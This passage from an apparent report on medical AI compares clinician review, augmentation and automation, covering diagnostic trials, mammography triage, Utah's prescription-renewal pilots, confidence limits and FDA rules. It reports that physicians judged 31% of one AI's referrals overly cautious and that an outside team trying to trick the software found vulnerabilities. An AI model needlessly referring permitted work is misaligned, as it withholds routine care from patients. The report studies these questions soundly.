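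The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Let *H* be the average harm of an error that the reviewer corrects, and *S* the average harm of one that the reviewer introduces. Review then reduces harm if pcH > (1 − p)fS. In the 1% example, the reviewer corrects 5 errors in every 1,000 outputs and introduces about 20. If the corrected errors are missed blood clots and the introduced ones are unnecessary scans, review still reduces harm if a missed clot is more than about four times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. Waiting for review can also cause harm, which belongs on the right-hand side and, for the defibrillator, outweighs everything else.

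The value of *c* depends on whether the clinician and the model fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) works through a hypothetical audit in which each judges the same 1,000 cases separately. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, roughly half the 1.5% in the audit.

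With the same figures, a clinician who reviews the model but always prefers their own answer corrects 6.0 of the 7.5 percentage points of model error, so *c* is high, at 0.8. But the clinician also replaces correct answers with wrong ones in 8.0 of the 92.5 points that the model got right, so *f* is about 0.086. The error after review is 1.5% plus 8.0%, or 9.5%, which is the clinician's own error rate. To improve on the model, the clinician has to recognize when to defer to it. The two disagree in at least 14% of cases, and the model is right in 8 of those 14 points, so whoever settles these disagreements has to be right more than 57% of the time to beat the model alone. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending them to an independent second clinician.

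"Automation and Augmentation in Clinical AI: Assigning Authority by Competency" calls for each hospital to measure the overlap on its own cases, which would take a lot of cases. Its example of a no-go threshold is a rate of shared failures above 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Even if the errors were independent, the pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could collect enough cases for every task of every product.

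Evidence from outside medicine suggests that *f* can be far higher than 2%. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people detecting deception with help from a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time. Even if they corrected none of the model's errors, they must have rejected about 16% of its correct answers. Doctors probably do better within their own specialty, but how much better still has to be measured.

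### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

The most useful studies compare all three arrangements on the same cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes in detail a trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2024, in which fifty physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, with or without a language model. In 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reused the cases and scoring with 70 clinicians. This time, a customised GPT-4 analysed each case independently of the clinician, then set out where the two agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis.

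| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025, patient management | Lower than AI alone | Equal to AI alone | Equal to clinicians with AI |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026, diagnosis (means) | 75% | 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second | 87% |

Scores for clinicians alone were similar across the two diagnosis trials, and so were scores for AI alone, but clinicians with AI did much better in the later trial. How much is lost by involving a clinician therefore seems to depend on how the clinician and the AI work together. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between either type of team and the AI alone, so their trial does not show that the clinicians made the AI's answers either worse or better.

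Broader reviews reach similar conclusions. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI helps clinicians, junior ones most, but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, may explain why. It found that collaboration tended to help on tasks where humans already outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI outperformed humans, as the review formula predicts.

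Whether experts improve on the AI can also depend on what is measured. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts used AI to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Experts working with the AI typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual awakenings. But when they reviewed its output afterwards as a quality check and could see how the AI had reached it, they often beat the AI on the total counts, which matter more clinically.

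Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 real visits in which an AI questioned the patient online and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to that advice then saw the patient. According to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the two made different recommendations in 199 cases, and in 111 of those at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physician's recommendation was worse in 71 cases and the AI's in 40. If every difference came from the physician overruling the AI, the physician improved on the AI's recommendation in roughly 40 cases and made it worse in 71. However, physicians may not have read the AI's advice, and the study covered only common acute complaints.

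AI can also check the clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians at Penda Health, a Kenyan network of clinics, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with such a tool. A later randomised trial followed more than 9,600 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported that the tool improved clinicians' notes and recommendations. However, ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, and the difference was not significant.

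That result is a reason to be careful with all the scores above. The three-way trials measured the quality of answers, and better answers may not make patients healthier. The trials also used GPT-4, which is now old. Newer models probably make fewer errors on the same cases, which would make it harder for a reviewer to help.

### The 2026 dispute over final authority

In August 2026, *JAMA* published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?", an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). Medical Economics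 quotes their conclusion that keeping humans in the loop is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

The American Medical Association had adopted the opposite position in June. Its policy describes AI as an assistive tool and calls physician oversight essential whenever patient care involves AI. Most doctors seem to agree. In a survey by the physician network Sermo, reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of respondents wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without physician oversight.

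Both sides have a stake in the question. The head of a health technology company co-wrote the essay, and the survey asked doctors about their own authority, so its results show what doctors want rather than what is safest for patients.

Some of the disagreement disappears when the question is about particular tasks. The essay concerns cognitive work, and its argument against human review applies where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It gives physicians a central role in deciding which responsibilities they should lead and which ones technology can safely support. Both positions allow software to schedule appointments, but neither gives a hospital much reason to let it decide whether a frail patient would want surgery.

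The disagreement is harder to settle for tasks such as diagnosis, where the evidence is in dispute. AMA chief executive John Whyte objected that some of the studies behind the essay were simulations and that others contradicted it, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). One of his examples was an Oxford trial in which members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. AI helped them no more than a standard internet search did, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

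In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the Oxford participants were describing someone else's illness, and that a person with the worst headache of their life would have told the AI so. They point instead to AMIE, a Google system. Expert physicians rated it favourably 97% of the time for drawing out patients' complaints, compared with 50% for doctors. But AMIE interviewed actors, who were also describing illnesses they did not have, so the 461 real visits are better evidence for their case.

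The physician Robert Wachter raises an objection to dividing medicine into tasks at all, using the analogy of a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door and finds out too late that the doorman did more than open the door. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in intensive care, recalls several patients whose scans and scores showed no change. She acted on a sense that something was wrong, and believes that relying on the data would have led to a different outcome each time. Such memories are weak evidence, because people tend to forget the hunches that came to nothing. Still, a hospital that scores each task separately could miss a contribution that falls outside all of them. To detect it, the hospital would have to compare what happens to patients over a whole course of care.

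"Final authority" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a physician approves every output. Under the formula, that would probably do harm on tasks where the software rarely errs and the reviewer's mistakes are as serious as the software's. It could also mean that physicians decide which tasks the software does alone, audit the results and can stop it. Pan and colleagues' tier 3 is much like this second arrangement, and a doctor could support it while still insisting on oversight.

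## Systems that hold more than one mode, and how a task gains or loses automation

Several products already have final authority over part of their work. Some divide authority by task, as the heart patch does. Others divide it by case, handling the easy cases of a task alone and leaving the harder ones to people. These products can have two modes for what looks like a single task, which makes their labels harder to write.

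### Dividing authority by task

In 2025 Google tested a restricted version of AMIE, its medical interviewing system. The software takes the patient's history by itself and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, but it may not give the patient individual medical advice. A physician reads the draft afterwards, edits it and decides what to tell the patient. History-taking is therefore automated, while diagnosis and planning are augmented.

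The two tasks are not fully separate, because the physician works from an interview the software conducted. If the software never asks about a family history of blood clots, the physician reads a history that doesn't mention them and may not notice the omission. The patients in Google's test were actors, so the test gives little idea of how often this would happen in a clinic.

Diabetic eye screening is a simpler case because the software has only one task. It examines photographs of the retina, often taken in a primary care clinic, and decides whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. No specialist reads the photographs before the patient gets the result, so the whole product can be classed as automation.

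The accuracy requirement is correspondingly strict. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025), in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, explain that US regulators expect the lower bound of such a device's confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) and specificity, measured against a demanding reference standard based on prognosis. Ophthalmologists catch only 30% to 40% of cases by that standard, so they would fail the same test. Abràmoff founded a company that sells one of these devices and has an interest in that comparison, but it does show that regulators can require more accuracy from a device than anyone requires of the people who do the task now.

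Hunt and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on a public set of retinal images, using a more lenient standard. The best, GPT-4o, detected 88% of diseased cases but correctly identified only 63% of healthy ones. Newer models may do much better, but they would still need the same kind of trial before a clinic could let them work unchecked.

### Dividing authority by case

The Berlin company Vara makes software that reads mammograms. On 2 September 2026, it announced a European certificate that allows the software to clear some of them without a radiologist, as TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reported. The software can report exams it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads every other exam, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

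The same task had a different mode eighteen months earlier. Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a March 2025 product listing based on the company's information, describes software that sorted exams into three groups. For exams classified as normal with high confidence, the software filled in the report in advance, but a radiologist still read the exam. It gave no classification when confidence was low. For exams classified as highly suspicious with high confidence, it issued a warning only after a radiologist had rated the exam normal or benign. The warning checks the radiologist's work, as monitoring does, but it counts as augmentation because it comes in time to change the decision.

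In October 2025 Vara released new software certified as an independent second reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*. The 2026 certificate lets the software clear the clearly normal exams without a radiologist. European screening programmes read every mammogram twice, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, but the certificate calls for only one radiologist on the exams that the software does not clear. Depending on how a programme uses the software, a suspicious mammogram could also lose a human reader.

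ChestLink, made by the company Oxipit, does something similar with chest X-rays. It reports the normal ones and leaves the rest to radiologists.

In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, a radiologist read every mammogram. Software scored the exams for risk, and a second radiologist read the high-risk ones. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings than under standard double reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common.

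In both the Vara and MASAI designs, the software sets how much human attention an exam gets, and nobody checks that decision at the time. Dividing authority by case therefore adds the task of sorting cases, which is automated even where radiologists read every image.

| System | Task | Mode | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted AMIE | Taking the history | Automation | A physician reads it afterwards |
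| Restricted AMIE | Diagnosis and plan | Augmentation | A physician edits and approves them before the patient hears |
| Diabetic eye screening | Detecting retinopathy | Automation | Nobody at the time |
| Vara, 2026 | Sorting exams and reporting the clearly normal ones | Automation | Nobody at the time, but the company monitors each site |
| Vara, 2026 | Reading the other exams | Augmentation | At least one radiologist, before the result goes out |
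| MASAI | Sorting exams by risk | Automation | Nobody at the time |
| MASAI | Reading every exam | Augmentation | One or two radiologists, before the result goes out |

Anyone who claims that a program is competent at sorting has to state how many cancers end up among the exams that nobody reads. Overall accuracy is almost useless here because, according to Vara, about 97% of mammograms are normal, so a program that called every exam normal would be right about 97% of the time.

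The error rate among cleared exams can be misleading because it can be much lower than the share of cancers the software misses. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The software clears 6,000 exams, including those of 3 women with cancer. It is wrong on 0.05% of the exams it clears, but it has missed 5% of the cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those three cancers two radiologists would have found.

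Vara's evidence includes PRAIM, a prospective observational study of more than 460,000 women at 12 German centres, as AuntMinnieEurope reported. Radiologists still read the exams, so the study mainly tested augmentation. It can also support the case for automation, because radiologists judged the exams that the software would have cleared. But they could see the software's classification, so their judgements were not an independent check on it.

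### How a task moves towards automation

A cautious hospital would begin with silent running, in which the software processes live cases but clinicians make their decisions as usual, without seeing its output. The developer then compares the output with those decisions. This puts no patient at risk and keeps the clinicians' judgements independent, but it cannot show how clinicians would respond to the software.

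Next, a clinician reviews every output before it takes effect. Later, outputs take effect immediately and a clinician reviews all of them afterwards, then eventually only a sample. Review beforehand can stop a wrong prescription, while review the next day may catch it before the patient has taken many pills. Sampled review leaves most wrong prescriptions in place and is mainly useful for estimating how many there are.

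Utah has published the terms of several pilots that follow these stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can together waive state rules for one company for a limited time. In the best-known pilot, software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

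A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. Finally, it approves the renewal or refers the patient to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

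The contract is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. It requires physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. Physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients retrospectively, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

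In January 2026 Doctronic described different terms to Fortune (2026), with review of the first 250 renewals in each medication category and then of a random 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page confirms that the state changed the rule. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to advance, and now it needs 250 in each category. The office also has to approve the move.

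The second phase is less clear. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes clinicians reviewing prescriptions soon after the software issues them, which fits the contract. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the company checking 10% of cases. For the next 1,000 patients, that would mean roughly 1,000 reviews under the first account and 100 under the second.

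The change to separate groups brings the pilot closer to assigning authority by competency, since success with blood-pressure pills no longer qualifies antidepressants for automation. The groups may still be too broad. If they follow the classes in the contract's list of drugs, "Inflammation/Pain" would include both cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, and hydroxychloroquine, which can damage the retina and requires regular eye checks. Doctronic could then complete 250 clean renewals in that group without ever renewing hydroxychloroquine.

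Other companies in Utah have different terms:

| Pilot | Reviewed before release | Reviewed after release | Later | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals (original contract) | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Benchmarks, but no figures |
| Legion Health, mental health renewals | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
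| Nolla Health, first prescriptions for acne | 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

The Legion terms come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla's patient numbers come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and its pass mark comes from the state's FAQ page. These two sources also differ. According to the FAQ page, two physicians must approve each early prescription, and the pass mark is set over "hundreds of cases". The ASCO AI in Oncology article mentions one physician and a first stage of 100 patients.

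Nolla has the lowest pass mark, even though its software diagnoses a condition and starts a treatment, while the others only continue one. But the software is allowed to prescribe only creams and gels for acne that isn't severe, and a wrong acne cream does much less harm than wrongly renewing a psychiatric drug.

### Doctronic's first results

The latest published results cover Doctronic's first five months, all in phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and counting approval by either physician raises agreement to 97%.

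The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases to which the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the score. If the second physician had also reviewed the other 91%, they would presumably have objected to some of those cases.

Doctronic would fail Legion's 98% standard on either figure. It would fail Nolla's 95% standard with 91% and pass with 97%. Doctronic's contract lists agreement as a benchmark but sets no number, so its result depends on which count the state accepts. It was still in phase one after seven months, which at least suggests that the state was not advancing it on a timetable.

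Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but if physicians often disagree among themselves, their agreement with the software cannot reliably show whether its error rate is 1% or 3%. The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. They could tell whether the decision fitted the interview, but had no direct way to tell whether a poor question had led the patient to leave out a symptom.

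Doctronic had told Fortune that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The company's proposal to the state gives the same figure for treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. Agreement on renewing long-term prescriptions, a different task, was 91%. The measures may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to check which task an agreement rate was measured on.

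The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians called 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the software approved every case that physicians thought it had needlessly referred, approvals would rise from 72% to about 81% of requests. About one in nine approvals would then be of a kind that the earlier version had referred to a physician, and the phase one results would include no approvals of that kind.

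The pilot has had strong opposition. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending it immediately, in a letter that 11 of the 14 members signed. They warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians said that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. As in Wachter's argument about the hotel doorman, a physician who handles a renewal may be doing more than renewing the prescription.

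Doctronic's proposal gives the partial answer that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An interview about side effects and blood tests could improve on that. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of phase one, but the board mainly objected to software that authorises refills independently, which the later phases allow.

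### What a run of clean cases can prove

Suppose that reviewers check the first 250 renewals in a drug group and find no errors at all. The true error rate could still be well above zero, and the calculation used for the 59 randomly drawn cells shows how far. If the software makes an error with probability *p* in each case, the limit is the value of *p* that makes the chance of *n* clean cases in a row 5%:

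(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

| Clean cases in a row | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

250 clean renewals show only that the software gets fewer than about 12 in every 1,000 wrong. To show that it gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong, reviewers would need about 3,000 clean renewals. Each drug group must be assessed separately, so clean renewals in one group do not lower the upper limit on the error rate for another.

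Rare but serious errors are the hardest to rule out. If the software overlooks a dangerous drug interaction once in every 5,000 renewals, reviewers have about a 5% chance of seeing this error in the first 250. Over 100,000 renewals, it would happen about 20 times.

Real runs usually include some disagreements, and the pass marks allow for them. Legion needs more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, so it can have up to four disagreements. With four, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3.6%. A system that truly disagreed with physicians 3% of the time would pass this test by luck about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would fail it about 11% of the time. A larger first stage would reduce both kinds of mistake but take more of physicians' time.

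The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a proportion *c* of errors, the upper limit on the total error rate after *n* clean cases becomes 3/(cn). If reviewers catch half of the errors, 250 clean cases still allow an error rate of up to 2.4%. The rule also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones. People who sign up early for an AI pilot may be younger or healthier than those who come later, and the limit would not apply to a group that the first 250 did not represent.

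Whether 1.2% is too high depends on how often physicians make errors with the same renewals. Doctronic's contract does not require a comparison group in which physicians handle renewals as usual, so the pilot will not show whether 1.2% is too high.

Sampled review has a similar weakness after a task becomes automated. Suppose the software handles 2,000 renewals a month and physicians check 5% of them, or 100. If an update raised the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, the software would make about 20 errors a month instead of 10. The reviewers would see one error a month on average, and in more than a third of months they would see none. They could take a long time to notice the change.

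### How a task loses automation

A system can hand a single case back to a clinician, or a task can lose its automated mode. The Utah contracts set detailed rules for handing back single cases. For example, Legion's software must refer a patient who shows signs of suicidality or mania, and Nolla's must block or refer anyone who is pregnant. These rules don't address a fault that affects every case the software classifies as routine.

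The newer pilots, including Nolla's, have an explicit trigger for withdrawing automation. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, the company must notify the state within 24 hours, pause the automated pathway and return to physician review of every case. Doctronic's contract has no comparable provision for returning to the previous phase. The state can change the terms or end the pilot at any time, and according to the FAQ page, a missed benchmark "stops the advance". Stopping the advance keeps a task in its current phase, so it does little if the task is already automated.

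A system can also lose authority over only part of its task. Utah has removed two drugs from the list that Doctronic's software has authority over. One of them is flecainide, which steadies the heart's rhythm but can be dangerous for people with certain other heart conditions. Vara's monitoring allows a similar adjustment by location. It sets a separate operating point (how sure the software must be before it clears an exam) for each screening site, and it tracks changes in the mammography equipment. A site with a new machine could therefore return to full human reading while the others continued as before.

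It is wise to watch for changes in equipment because harm can take a long time to appear. A cancer in a wrongly cleared mammogram may go unnoticed for a year or two, and by then the software could have cleared many thousands more mammograms. Software updates also require new checks. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training, but the phases in its contract count patients regardless of software version, so an updated model can be credited with the previous model's record.

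Some problems may not appear in ordinary use. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, an outside team that tried to trick the software found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though physicians were still approving every renewal.

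Returning to full review also requires enough physicians to do it. At five minutes per review, 2,000 renewals a month take about 167 hours, or roughly one full-time physician. At 50,000 renewals a month, full review would need about 26 physicians, and a company that had automated the task to save physicians' time would probably not have that many available. The realistic alternative would be to stop offering renewals, which could leave patients without their medicine. A plan for withdrawing automation therefore needs to specify, before the volume grows, who would take over the work.

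### Whether patients do better

All these stages test whether the software makes the decisions that physicians would make. Few studies measure whether patients are healthier as a result. Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Only 3 had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

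The count relies on matching devices to trial registrations and publications, so it could miss a trial whose records do not clearly name the device. Many of the devices also perform limited tasks, and software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, for example, may not need a trial of whether patients live longer. The case for such a trial is much stronger when software decides on its own, because no clinician is there to notice when an accurate answer does not help the patient.

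MASAI did better by following women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. Utah's plans are weaker on this point. After three months, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit and that most of those measurements would come in later phases. In phase three, Doctronic's contract adds benchmarks for patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, although the company's main argument for the pilot is that people fall ill when they run out of medicine. Pharmacies record when patients collect their drugs, so the state could compare how many days patients go without medicine when the software handles renewals with how many they go without it when a clinic does.

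## How regulators draw the line by function

Utah can set terms task by task because it signs a separate agreement with each company. National regulators need rules that cover thousands of products. In the United States, those rules already work partly by function, but they mainly determine whether a function counts as a medical device, not how much of the thinking it takes over.

### Devices, functions and the exception for advice

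Under US law, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not usually regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling or billing. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes three risk classes for devices, from Class I (low) to Class III (high).

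One product can combine functions that need FDA review as devices with functions that don't. In a 2020 policy on such products, the FDA defined a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three. The agency reviews only the functions that need it, but it may examine how the others affect them. For example, if an appointment tool could slow down the analysis of a heart rhythm, the maker would have to address that in its application.

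Congress made a further exception in 2016 for some software that advises health professionals. A function is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
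4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exception in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's law firm advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers whether software supports or replaces a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can review the basis of a recommendation. The 2022 version expected software to offer a choice of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

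For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches its advice and how it performed in testing. The professional should also be able to see which patient information the software used and which was missing. A stroke team with two minutes cannot work through all that, so urgent advice is a poor fit for the exception.

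The condition requires only that a professional be able to review the reasons for a suggestion, so software could qualify even if its users accepted every suggestion without reading the reasons.

Suppose the company behind the heart patch sells it with three functions. The rules would probably apply like this:

| Function | Status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a follow-up appointment | Not a device, because the work is administrative | The software decides from the heart rhythm how soon the patient needs to be seen |
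| Detecting an abnormal rhythm | A device, because it analyses a signal | Having a cardiologist check every result would not change it |
| Listing guideline options for preventing a stroke, with reasons, for a cardiologist | Not a device, if the cardiologist can review the basis | The software gives the advice to the patient, or hides the reasons |

A function's device status does not show whether it is automated or augments a clinician's work. The booking function is automated and unregulated. Rhythm detection is regulated as a device even in a clinic where a cardiologist reads every trace and uses the software as a second opinion. A hospital therefore can't infer from a product's clearance which of its functions need a clinician's attention.

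The example also shows a limit of the multiple-function policy, which deals with unreviewed functions that interfere with reviewed ones. Here the greater danger is that an error in the reviewed function will affect the use of the unreviewed one. If the patch reports atrial fibrillation that isn't there, even a flawless list of options could lead to an unnecessary blood thinner. The FDA could consider that risk when it reviews the detector, but it would not review the list.

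### The FDA's grid

The rules depend on a maker being able to say where one function ends and the next begins. That is harder with a chatbot, which could book an appointment, explain a heart rhythm and discuss blood thinners in the same conversation.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Still, the paper comes closer than existing US rules to rating functions by how much authority they have.

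It does this with a grid. One axis describes the function's activity and independence, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along it:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
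- **Action under a professional's supervision.** The action might be assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders.
- **Fully autonomous action**, where the software does such things by itself.

The other axis is the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, reports several of the discussion paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid and advising on a daily insulin dose adjustment is high, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is lower than autonomously starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, because the clot-dissolving drug can cause a fatal bleed.

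The activity axis only partly matches the authority modes. Supervised action could be augmentation if the supervisor works through each case before the prescription goes out, or automation if the supervisor checks a list the next morning. The grid has no position for monitoring.

More importantly, the axis describes what the output does, while a mode describes who does the reasoning. When the software summarises a heart-failure patient's record for a cardiologist who no longer opens it, the mode is automation, but the summary would sit at the safest end of the axis because it is only non-directive information.

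The paper describes a partial remedy for this. The FDA is considering placing functions that produce measurements, processed signals or laboratory test results higher on the consequence axis, even when they don't direct anyone to act, because users often cannot check these outputs themselves. The same reasoning would apply to a summary that nobody compares with the record.

### What moves a function on the grid

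Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". For example, a chatbot might tell a patient that their symptoms fit a heart attack and that the nearest emergency room is two miles away. Few people would read this as neutral information, even though the chatbot has not told the patient to go. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such an output less directive.

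The FDA is also considering whether the same function is riskier when used by a patient rather than a professional, or by a generalist rather than a specialist, because less expert users are less able to spot mistakes. A suggested insulin dose that a diabetes specialist would immediately reject could look reasonable to a patient.

A tool's function can also move along the activity axis during a conversation, without any change in the software. A patient might start by asking what atrial fibrillation is and, twenty messages later, ask whether to skip tonight's pill. The FDA would assess such tools on realistic conversations instead of single answers.

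For software that decides whether someone needs urgent care, the FDA is considering the harms of sending too few people to hospital and of sending too many. The first delays treatment, while the second causes anxiety and unnecessary care, and people may eventually stop trusting the warnings. Suppose one in every 100 people who describe a certain kind of chest pain has an emergency. Software that sent all 100 to hospital would be wrong 99 times, but it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only missed emergencies.

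The grid does not yet have consequences for manufacturers. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the grid does not show which functions are devices, how its regions correspond to Classes I to III, or how much testing each region would require. The FDA could take years to answer these questions. It published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance came years after that.

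### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA borrows its approach to testing from medical training. Nobody could test a chatbot on everything a patient might type, just as examiners do not test doctors on every case they might meet. The paper therefore describes a competency assessment, in which a maker would first test the device outside the clinic (benchmarking) and then confirm the results under real or realistic conditions.

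Benchmarking has ten elements, of which a maker would use those that suit the device's purpose and risk. Innolitics lists them, and they fall into four groups:

| Group | What the tests cover | Failures they could reveal |
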